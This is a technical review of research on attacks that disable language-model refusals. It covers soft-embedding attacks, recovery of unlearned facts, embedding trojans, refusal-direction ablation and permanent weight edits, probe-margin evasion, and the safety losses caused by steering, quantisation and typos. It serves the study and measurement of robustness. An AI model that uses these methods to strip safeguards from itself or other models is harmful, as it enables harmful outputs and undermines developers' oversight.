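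This works because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, as the same group noted in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023). A successful attack is evidence that the model can produce harmful text and that its refusal depends heavily on the first few words, but not that the model was inclined to say "Sure".

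When the vectors were optimised separately for each request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests for every model, except Vicuna with a single vector, where the rate was 99.4%. These rates count the attack as successful if any reply during the optimisation complied. When only the first reply containing the target opening was counted, the rate on Llama 2 was as low as 68.5%. For comparison, the published rates for GCG were 56% on Llama 2 and 99% on Vicuna.

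Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, a test that gibberish would pass. Gibberish is unlikely to explain the results, however, because perplexity fell under attack and a toxicity classifier rated the replies significantly more toxic for every model except Vicuna. The researchers did not check whether the replies were correct, so the attack success rate is weak evidence of how useful the replies would be to a criminal.

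The attack also took little computation, needing nine optimisation steps on average to produce the agreeable opening. The researchers estimated that this was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens. They then optimised one set of vectors on 130 requests to Llama 2 and tested it on the other 390, where it succeeded 93.6% of the time. Fine-tuning the model to remove its safety training reached 88.8% and used more memory. But fine-tuning ran for 50 steps and the attack for 90, so the attack's higher success rate may just reflect its longer run. Its advantage in efficiency is clearer, since it had already matched 88.8% after 30 steps.

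Newer open models have been no more robust. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, report attack success rates of 95.3% on the released Gemma 2 9B and 93.8% on the released Llama 3.1 8B. Their attack steers the model towards a target harmful response, so some of that success could come from forcing the answer. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) finds that altered embeddings defeat the safety training of six open-weight models.

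### Recovering unlearned facts

Schwinn and colleagues also tried the attack on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 short-answer questions, of which the original model got 34.5% right and the unlearned one 3.6%. They again optimised the attack to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening, and checked that this opening did not give away the answer. The best attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%, close to the original's.

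The before and after figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the original and unlearned models each had one try per question, while the attack scored a point if the right answer appeared in any of its replies. With no attack, the unlearned model scored 27.8% when it had 100 tries at each question and a well-chosen amount of randomness, so repeated asking was enough to show that the knowledge was still in the model. The attack therefore beat repeated asking by only about two questions out of 55, and it did so only when answers were also read out from intermediate layers. Without those answers, the best attack scored 25.5%.

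The attack recovered fewer answers when it had more numbers to adjust. One vector recovered more answers than twenty vectors did, and vectors shared across all the questions recovered more than vectors fitted to each one. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the search produces the opening words without recovering the facts behind them. In the most convincing test, vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, which those vectors can't have contained.

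A second experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the facts and then made it unlearn some of them. Word overlap with the correct answers was 0.26 to 0.28 under ordinary prompting and 0.49 to 0.54 under attack. Some of that rise could come from the attack drawing on many replies. Running the same attack on a model never trained on these facts would show how much overlap comes from guessing.

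In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) included models that had never been trained on the facts in TOFU. They counted how many optimised vectors it took to extract each TOFU answer from Llama 2. The average was 3.07 for the model not trained on the facts, 2.95 for the model that had learned them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for seven unlearned versions. In a further test, one vector was enough to make a model output 150 random characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU.

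They conclude that embedding attacks can't audit unlearning. This holds for their attack, which used the answer itself as the target, but it doesn't carry over to an attack whose target leaves the answer out. Their measure is also very coarse. The number of vectors needed varied between questions by more than its average, and with a longer search one or two were enough for every answer. Kuratov and colleagues' threshold suggests a finer measure, since a text that the model already finds likely should need fewer bits of information from the vectors. An auditor could compare the smallest perturbation that works on each model, though this would need testing on models whose unlearning is known to have worked.

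### From an embedding back to words

Each token embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has room for 65,536 bits, but choosing a token takes only about 17, so almost none of the points that a search can reach are token embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues (2023) confirmed that the optimised vectors do not correspond to words. Easley and Farquhar found that 99% of sampled distances between token embeddings in Gemma 2 9B were above 0.025, while their search could move in steps thousands of times smaller.

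Rounding each vector to the nearest token usually ruins the attack. If the vector has moved less than half the distance to the closest other token, rounding restores the original token. If it has moved further, rounding can produce a new token, but this adds a second large shift that was not part of the optimisation.

A search over input embeddings can round to real tokens as it goes. Easley and Farquhar used one such method, PEZ, which adjusts the vectors but always tests the model on the nearest real tokens. It succeeded on 57.1% of requests to the released Gemma model, compared with 95.3% for an attack whose vectors never had to match tokens. The two attacks had different settings, so the 38-point gap is only a rough measure of how much rounding lowers the success rate. The choice of attack also affects how good a defence looks. Their strongest defence cut PEZ's success rate to 1.5%, but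 49.2% of the embedding attacks still succeeded.

An optimised embedding is also tied to one model, because every model has its own embedding table. It can't be pasted into a closed chatbot. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by writing the optimised vector into the model's table, in the row of an ordinary token. The attack is then a trojan, set off when anyone types that token. In the paper's test, a Vicuna model altered this way refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions. The attacker still has to persuade people to download the altered model.

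### Images and audio

Ordinary users have some control over the input embeddings of models that accept images. In many of these models, an encoder turns the image into vectors and inserts them among the text embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any row of the token table. An attacker with access to the weights can follow gradients from the reply back through the encoder to the pixels. Pixel values are whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, but the steps are so small that rounding to them weakens the attack much less than rounding embeddings to the nearest tokens. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 of these values, or about 1.2 million bits. The encoder passes on only part of that information and limits which vectors an image can produce, so the user has less control than someone who writes the vectors directly.

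Fort argued in 2023 that models would be exposed to his attack through image inputs and through retrieval systems that feed in stored documents as vectors, but he tested neither. Some direct evidence for images already existed. Schwinn and colleagues' 2023 paper cites experiments by Carlini and colleagues in which altered images defeated the safety training of models that accept them, at a time when automated text attacks mostly failed. GCG appeared soon afterwards and made text attacks much stronger, so images no longer have the same advantage. Schwinn and colleagues also argue that audio is vulnerable because it is continuous, but they offer no experiment.

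Those findings are three years old and do not establish how vulnerable current models are. An outsider also lacks access to a closed model's gradients and would have to optimise an image on an open model. Unlike an embedding, the image can then be uploaded to the closed model, but it passes through a different encoder into a different model, and the geometry does not guarantee that it will still work.

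## Moving activations along the refusal direction

The embedding attacks in the previous section searched for a vector, using a target text as a guide. Computing a refusal direction requires no search or target text, only subtracting the average activations for one set of requests from those for another. The same vector also works on requests that weren't used to compute it. Like Che and colleagues' universal attacks, it therefore avoids answer-forcing.

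### Computing the direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the marker tokens that the chat format places between the instruction and the reply. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between their activations comes from the instruction. For each layer and marker token, they computed a difference in means, r, by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones.

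This gives many candidate vectors per model. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on 64 further instructions and kept the one whose removal made refusals least likely. The chosen vector also had to cause refusals when added, and its removal had to leave replies to harmless instructions almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last layers, where a direction could work just by blocking the word "I", which begins most refusals. In a later check, Llama 3 8B without the direction could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so removing the direction hadn't just blocked the words.

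### Removing the direction and adding it

To remove the direction, Arditi and colleagues used directional ablation at every layer and every token position, in the prompt and in the reply. With r̂ for the vector r scaled to length 1, each activation becomes

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public list, ablating the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B cut the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. The share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ because some replies neither refuse nor do harm. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence of a flat Earth, an ablated Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

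Adding r at a single layer had the opposite effect, causing models to refuse harmless requests and make up reasons for refusing. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga can be dangerous and that nobody should attempt it without guidance.

An attacker with the weights can make the ablation permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it never writes along r̂. This is mathematically equivalent to ablating r̂ while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computation costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Unlike retraining, the method needs no examples of harmful answers. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) uses the same ablation to make models refuse fewer harmless requests.

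The edit lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than one point on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around conspiracy theories, stereotypes and other misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Subtracting r at one layer suppressed refusals about as well as ablation but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On Llama 3 8B's own normal replies, the average loss per token rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Subtraction moves every activation by the full length of r, even on harmless requests that the model would not have refused.

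The meaning of the direction is less certain. In the four base models Arditi and colleagues examined, activations on harmful requests already lined up with the direction taken from the chat version, so safety training seems to have attached refusal to a distinction the models had already learned. Arditi and colleagues accept that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that it could represent harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues later separated a harmfulness direction at the instruction's own tokens from a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marks the request as harmful.

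### Signs that one direction is not enough

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results on HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, make it hard to accept that this holds for every model. The table gives the attack success rate of the permanent edit with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request.

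| Model | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt includes an instruction to be safe, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack still succeeded on 75.5% of requests when Qwen 7B had Llama 2's prompt.

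Ablation sets every activation's component along r̂ to zero, whatever the prompt. If the edited Llama 2 refuses a request only with the system prompt, other directions must carry the information that causes the difference.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for refusal directions. Their search starts from a random vector and adjusts it so that adding it causes refusals, while ablating it produces answers to harmful requests and leaves replies to harmless ones unchanged. The resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, with a drop in TruthfulQA scores that was about 40% smaller.

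They then searched for whole regions of directions. Take n perpendicular unit vectors b₁ … bₙ and form every combination with weights that are not negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

A refusal cone is a region between several vectors in which every direction controls refusal. With two perpendicular vectors, it is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Directions sampled from larger cones were less reliable, and the weakest ones had considerably lower success rates. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

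The directions in a cone could still all act through a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers compute new activations from the altered ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means still weakened the difference-in-means component in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

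Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still suppressed refusal better than random vectors, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better than ablating any one alone, and ablating four together worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers didn't produce a similar improvement. This is fairly good evidence that more than one mechanism controls refusal, at least in that model. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target texts, which they had produced by ablating the original difference in means. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

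Steering along different refusal directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

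Ablating a single direction can disable refusal even when several directions contribute to it, provided that the model needs all of them to refuse. If any one of them is enough, the model will still refuse after the ablation and will look robust.

### Ablation as a step towards a probe's boundary

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, offer a different reason for failed ablations: the step may be too short. They start from a linear probe that separates refused requests from answered ones,

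φ(h) = w·h + b

where w has length 1. A positive φ predicts a refusal and a negative φ predicts an answer. The boundary is the set of points where φ is zero, and the shortest route to it from an activation h ends at

h′ = h − φ(h)w

If w is r̂ and b is zero, this is the formula for directional ablation. Piras and colleagues conclude that ablation carries each activation exactly to the boundary, where the probe is undecided, and call this a minimum-confidence attack. Their alternative, Controlled Latent-space Evasion, continues past the boundary by a margin m:

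h′ = h − (φ(h) + m)w

The probe's score at the new point is −m.

They also read the margin as a probability. Under a logistic model, a margin of 0 corresponds to a predicted 50% chance of compliance, and a margin of 2.94 to 95%. This reading requires calibrated scores, but their probes are support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, rescaled so that w has length 1. φ is therefore a distance in activation space, and the same distance can be large in one model and trivial in another. The margin is a sensible way to control the strength of the step, but the percentages are not calibrated probabilities.

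Piras and colleagues trained one probe per layer on up to 128 harmful requests the model refused and 128 harmless ones it answered. An automated search then chose a run of consecutive layers and a margin for each layer, trying at least 500 settings per model and scoring the replies on a validation set. The projective variant moves every token's activation past the probe's boundary by that layer's margin, including each new token as the model generates its reply. The additive variant computes the step once, at the last token before the reply, and adds that vector at every position.

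### Results on 15 models

The test covered nine instruction-tuned models and six that reason at length, accept images or both. One of the nine, a version of Mistral 7B, had been trained with representation rerouting, a defence that pushes activations on harmful content away from their original values. Piras and colleagues used HarmBench's standard requests and its automatic judge, and averaged the results of two runs. The table gives results for seven of the models and the mean over all 15.

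| Model | Ablation | Projective | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.80% | 87.42% | 94.96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.32% | 89.94% | 92.45% |
| Mistral 7B with rerouting | 8.80% | 80.50% | 83.02% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.60% | 86.79% | 95.60% |
| Phi-4 15B | 0.60% | 75.47% | 78.61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.66% | 95.60% | 100.00% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 96.22% | 96.85% | 99.37% |
| Mean of 15 models | 47.33% | 88.34% | 92.24% |

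The projective variant's mean success rate of 88.34% is 41.01 points higher than ablation's, but few models show a gap close to that average. Ablation succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests on five of the fifteen models, and those five account for about two-thirds of the total difference. On the other ten, the projective variant was ahead by about 21 points on average, though by less than one point on Ministral 3 14B.

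The most striking contrast, on Llama 2 7B, depends on a surprisingly low baseline for ablation. Piras and colleagues ran the published code and got 1.80%, whereas Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without it, also on HarmBench. Piras and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Measured against 79.9%, the projective variant's lead would be under 8 points. Wollschläger and colleagues' method also did much worse here than in their own tests, where it was competitive with a difference in means. In this comparison it averaged about 26%, against 47% for ablation.

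To test whether their method won because it had more tuning, Piras and colleagues also tuned the older methods' settings, using the same validation requests and four models on which these baselines had done comparatively well. The additive variant averaged 91.20%. The best competitor, which ablates several directions at once, averaged 79.71%, and ablation of a single direction stayed at 68.08% because no other layer worked better. Extra tuning therefore explains little of the gap on these four models. The test did not include any of the five models on which ablation nearly always failed.

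Varying only the margin provides better evidence that it matters. At a margin of zero, the additive variant almost never succeeded, and its success rate rose steadily as the margin increased. Replacing the trained probes with difference-in-means probes also weakened the attack, as did intervening at every layer.

Longer steps do not always work better, though. The additive variant usually had the larger margins, so Piras and colleagues tested the projective variant with those margins on ten models. Its mean success rate fell from 87.86% to 64.15%. On Llama 2 7B, it fell from 87.42% to 28.30%. The longer step also damaged that model's ability to answer ordinary questions, and its accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, dropped from 58.16% to 28.84%.

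### Other prompts, other languages and the cost to ability

Piras and colleagues tested whether the settings worked beyond HarmBench by applying them unchanged to 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which present harmful requests through role-play and indirect wording, and to 315 harmful requests each in Italian and Chinese. The results are means over 13 models.

| Requests | Ablation | Additive |
|---|---|---|
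| WildJailbreak | 57.92% | 92.36% |
| Italian | 17.82% | 53.94% |
| Chinese | 15.77% | 52.04% |

The additive variant beat ablation on every model and set, but in Italian and Chinese it succeeded only about half the time. Its probes were trained on English requests, so the boundary may be in a different place in other languages. The Italian and Chinese requests may also have been harder, and the judge read machine translations of the replies. The paper doesn't include results for the same requests in English, which would help to separate these explanations.

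The attack reduced general ability more than ablation did in Arditi and colleagues' tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 15 models lost an average of 3.5 points under the projective variant and 4.9 under the additive one. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 84.59% to 73.19% under the projective variant. The Mistral model with rerouting fell from 76.96% to 54.18% on ARC under the additive variant, so all its successful replies were read to check for gibberish, and they were judged coherent and relevant. An attacker can switch the intervention off for ordinary tasks, which a permanent change to the weights doesn't allow.

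Both variants require white-box access, meaning the attacker can read and change activations while the model runs. Piras and colleagues note that anyone with this access could already remove refusals by retraining the model, typically at a similar cost and with less expertise. The attack therefore adds little to what such a person can do, and is more useful for measuring how robust a model's refusals are.

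### Where zero lies

The claim that ablation stops at the boundary depends on setting b to zero. An example with invented numbers, using only the component along r̂, shows how much this assumption matters. In model A, harmful requests average 6 and harmless ones average 2. In model B, the averages are −1 and −5. Harmful requests average 4 higher than harmless ones in both models, so a reasonable probe would put its boundary midway between each model's two averages.

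| | Harmful average | Harmless average | Midpoint | After ablation | Margin of 1 past the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | −1 | −5 | −3 | 0 | −4 |

Ablation always sets the component to 0. In model A, 0 is 4 units past the midpoint and even beyond the harmless average. This is a much longer step than the one with a margin of 1, so ablation is not the weakest attack that crosses the boundary. In model B, ablation moves a harmful request from −1 to 0, away from the boundary and deeper into the refusal side. It also moves harmless requests from −5 to 0, which could make the model refuse them. In both models, the step with a margin of 1 ends just inside the compliant side.

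A probe with b = 0 would classify both averages in model A as refusals and both in model B as answers, so it would be right only half the time. The equivalence that Piras and colleagues prove is algebraically correct, but it concerns the boundary of this bias-free probe, which is useful only if zero lies between the two groups.

The results of Piras and colleagues suggest that ablation often doesn't land on a trained probe's boundary. If steps that stop at the boundary almost never succeed, then ablation's 96.22% on Ministral 3 14B probably comes from landing well past it, as in model A. On other models, their plots show ablated activations still among those of refused requests. Piras and colleagues take this as a sign that a minimum-confidence step is too weak, but the plots would look the same if zero lay on the refusal side of the boundary.

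Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, had already argued that zero is an arbitrary reference point, because typical activations can lie far from it. Their correction ablates the component and then puts back the harmless average:

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂ + (μ·r̂)r̂

Here μ is the mean activation on harmless requests. The component ends at 2 in model A and −5 in model B, which is 2 units past the midpoint in each. Marshall and colleagues tested a version of this on ten models. The benefit was clearest on a recurrent network from the RWKV family, which produced strings of random characters under plain ablation and coherent text under the corrected version. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation had been too strong an intervention in that model, so zero may have been far past the harmless average. Piras and colleagues did not test their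 method against this correction, so it is unclear how much of their method's lead over ablation it would remove.

### Reading a failed ablation as robustness

Model B is model A with 7 subtracted from every activation's component along the refusal direction. If the next layer of model B added the 7 back, the two models would give identical replies to every prompt, and harmful and harmless requests would be equally easy to separate in both. Ablation would suppress refusals in A but not in B. Real transformers can't undo the shift so simply, because each layer rescales its input by its length, which the shift changes. Still, training could shift the average components relative to zero without making refusal any harder to remove, and this would look like an improvement in a test that used only ablation.

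The five models on which ablation succeeded less than 10% of the time would all have passed such a test, yet the projective variant succeeded on 75% to 92% of requests to the same models. Ablation's success rate also varies with the requests. On Phi-4 15B, it succeeded on 0.60% of HarmBench requests, 15.56% of the Italian ones, 17.78% of the Chinese ones and 52.65% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Some WildJailbreak prompts may have worked without ablation, since they are worded to get past refusals.

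The edit can fail for reasons other than a misplaced zero. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), whose title uses a nickname for this edit, notes that results also depend on a layer and strength chosen by hand. Other directions may carry the refusal, as the results with Llama 2's system prompt suggest. The step may also be so long that the model's output stops making sense, as happened with the projective variant on Llama 2 7B.

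Testers can separate some of these causes by measuring where the harmful and harmless averages lie relative to zero. They can then move the component in stages from the harmful average to the harmless one and beyond, counting refusals and incoherent replies at each stage. If the model keeps refusing in coherent text at every stage, moving along that direction is not enough to disable refusal. Moving along other directions may still disable it, and the difference in means is only one of the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

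## Unintended changes from steering, compression and reworded inputs

Activations also change when nobody is trying to bypass a refusal. Developers steer models towards a tone or an output format, companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and users misspell words. Each of these can be a distribution shift, because safety training may not have included anything like it. Like an attack, the shift appears inside the model as a displacement δ of the activations.

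The linear probe from the previous section, φ(h) = w·h + b, gives a rough idea of which displacements should matter. A displacement changes the probe's score by

w·δ = ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between δ and w. A positive score predicts a refusal, so a long shift that points even slightly away from refusal can turn a refusal into a harmful reply. A shift at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, however long it is. Judging an unintended shift therefore requires both its size and its direction.

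### Steering towards something other than refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each vector is the difference in means between answers that show the behaviour and answers to the same multiple-choice questions that show its opposite. They then sent the steered models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template, prefix injection, tells the model to begin with an agreeable sentence. The other, refusal suppression, forbids apologies and refusals.

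Li and colleagues found that steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. The changes were largest with the templates and typically under 15 points on plain requests. One exception is their opening example, in which steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised the rate on plain requests from 4% to 42%. Adding a template raised it to 80%.

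Average changes were much smaller than these extremes. Across all behaviours and steering strengths, the mean change was between 1.5 and 4.2 points on plain requests, depending on the model, and between 1.4 and 20.6 points under prefix injection.

The meaning of a behaviour was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak. The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Under prefix injection, the correlation between their overlap and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. It was only 0.15 on Qwen 3B, although that model followed the pattern on plain requests and under refusal suppression. Each correlation rests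 on just nine vectors, but reversing a vector also roughly reversed its effect, which would not happen if steering were only causing general damage.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, because the same angle was associated with a bigger change in attack success on Qwen 32B than on Llama 7B. But the angle doesn't account for the steering vector's length, and models with longer activations usually have longer steering vectors. On plain requests, the effect was about the same size in all four Qwen models, so the evidence that sensitivity increases with model size is weak.

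To test whether the overlap causes the effect, they removed the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it. On the five larger models, this shrank the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, which is surprising because the overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between behaviours under prefix injection. Li and colleagues favour the explanation that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. A vector that opposes one of these directions may tend to oppose the others, in which case its overlap with the measured direction would predict the total effect well but cause only a small part of it. Later layers may also rebuild the component after it is removed.

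The audit did not include random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much harm steering does regardless of direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested random directions in *The Rogue Scalpel* and found that they raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The paper's abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference site gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. Steering along harmless features from a sparse autoencoder had comparable potential for harm.

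A random vector barely overlaps with a single refusal direction, so such overlap is unlikely to explain the result with random vectors. Adding a random vector could instead dilute the original signal, as suggested earlier for Gu and colleagues' noise.

### How a harmless vector could help a jailbreak

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where the developer adds a steering vector to make the model more useful, and a separate attacker can only send text. The researchers tested two vectors on three open models. One made the models more compliant, and the other made them answer in JSON.

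The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed and, as expected, it weakened refusals. On plain HarmBench requests, it raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector is a better test of harmless steering because its construction involved no refusals. It raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. Under CoP, an automated attack that rewrites requests with combinations of persuasive strategies, Llama 2 7B's rate rose from 77% to 88.75% with the JSON vector and to 95% with the compliance vector.

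Tests with two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, used only 50 requests. The JSON vector raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 14%, a difference of two requests. A written instruction to answer in JSON would be a useful comparison, since it might weaken refusals just as much.

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering, like the embedding attacks described earlier, works mainly by changing the first few words of the reply. A vector that makes an opening bracket or a helpful phrase more likely makes "I'm sorry" less likely, and the rest of the reply follows from the new opening.

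To test this, they took 125 harmful replies written by another model and compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models at each position. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. This fits the proposal, but the later agreement is partly a result of the test's design, because at later positions both models are given the start of a compliant reply and are likely to predict further compliance.

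They also argue that steering reduces a safety margin, which would explain why it helps other attacks. As an invented example, suppose a harmful request has a probe score of 3, steering lowers the score by 2, and a jailbreak template lowers it by 1.5. If the model refuses whenever the score is above zero, it still refuses after either change alone but complies after both, when the score is −0.5. Real effects may not simply add, but a reduced margin would also explain why Li and colleagues' audit found small changes on plain requests and large changes under templates.

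The direct evidence for a smaller margin is less convincing. Xiong and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances, and drew a boundary between harmful and harmless requests on the plot. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests across this boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. However, a boundary on a t-SNE plot does not correspond to a boundary in activation space. The two percentages are also close, even though the compliance vector weakened refusal more.

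### Keeping the behaviour without the safety cost

A developer who wants the steered behaviour could try to edit the vector so that it no longer weakens refusals. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, do this by removing a learned direction r̂ from the steering vector v:

v* = v − (v·r̂)r̂

This is the edit from the audit, except that r̂ is learned. Training selects a direction whose removal makes refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, while keeping the outputs on other prompts close to those under the original vector and adding no refusals of harmless requests. Without the last condition, false refusals rose by 13 percentage points in a test on Llama 3.1 8B.

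They tested three behaviours (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) on three models, with plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the mean attack success rate over all behaviours and attacks.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
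| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the standard refusal direction. It also worked against three automated attacks not used in training. On average, the edited vectors kept 88% of the original change in behaviour on Qwen 14B and slightly over 100% on the other two models. False refusals rose by up to about 4 points on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

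Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their results show that a vector can have nearly the same effect on behaviour with little or no loss of safety, which is all a developer needs. It is less clear whether the original vector contained a distinct harmful component, because the edited vectors often made models safer than they were without steering. On Qwen 7B, both adding and subtracting the edited vectors reduced the success of most jailbreaks. If a vector acted only through its component along a refusal direction, adding and subtracting it would have opposite effects, so some other mechanism must be involved. Perhaps a shift in either direction disrupts the jailbreak templates.

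### Compression as a perturbation

Compressing a model changes its activations too. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, so it rounds each one to the nearest available value. If an activation's coordinates lie between −8 and 8, 8 bits give 256 evenly spaced values and a maximum rounding error of about 0.03, while 4 bits give only 16 values and a maximum error of about 0.53. Rounding the weights changes activations indirectly. If a layer's weight matrix changes from W to W + E, its output for an activation h shifts by Eh.

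In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied seven techniques for approximating activations, keeping the weights at full precision to isolate the effect. Some of the techniques quantise activations, some set small coordinates to zero so that the computer can skip some calculations, and some replace complicated functions inside the model with polynomials. Polynomials are much easier to compute on encrypted data, so they are common in systems that hide a user's prompt from the company running the model.

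Safety declined in all ten models they tested. In their leading example, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on 520 AdvBench requests rose from 0.19% (one request) to 69.23% (360 requests), with almost no loss of general ability. Shahani and Scheutz's Gaussian noise made the same model give harmful replies to at most 31% of requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap may not mean much, but unintended approximation errors can clearly do as much damage as deliberate noise.

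Errors in the first few layers did the most damage, and errors in later layers had negligible effects. Early errors pass through more of the model, so they have more chances to affect whether it refuses. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations on harmful requests form clusters, and that approximation moves them towards the region of harmless ones. It isn't known why rounding pushes them in that direction. Rounding error depends on the activation, so it isn't random, but the method isn't designed to target refusals. Harmful requests may be closer to the boundary than harmless ones, in which case errors in all directions would make the model stop refusing harmful requests more often than they would make it refuse harmless ones.

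A compressed model can therefore pass a company's usual quality tests even though it has lost much of its safety training. Repeating the refusal tests on it would detect the loss.

### How typos and rewording move activations

A change to the prompt alters the embeddings, and the shift passes through every layer. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of typing "reaspn" for "reason". Such a spelling error can split a familiar word into rare fragments, so the model must infer the word from pieces that rarely appeared together in its training data. A paraphrase may use only common tokens but change their order and number. A translation usually changes almost every token.

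The resulting shift is hard to measure when the two versions of a prompt have different numbers of tokens. If a typo turns one token into three, the tenth activation in the original prompt and the tenth in the altered prompt may belong to different words, and subtracting them is meaningless. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the last token of each prompt, whose activation can draw on everything before it.

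The change also has to preserve the input's meaning, because otherwise a different reply doesn't show a failure. For this reason, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to study the limits of what models can generalise to, leaves digits alone when it adds typos. A reader can guess that "porblem" means "problem", but can't tell that an 8 was originally a 7.

Sparse autoencoders may also be sensitive to small shifts in a model's activations. In a typical design, a feature switches on when the value the autoencoder computes for it exceeds a threshold. A small shift could therefore switch features on or off without changing the model's reply, and a safety monitor that relies on those features could fail on misspelled text that the model still handles correctly.

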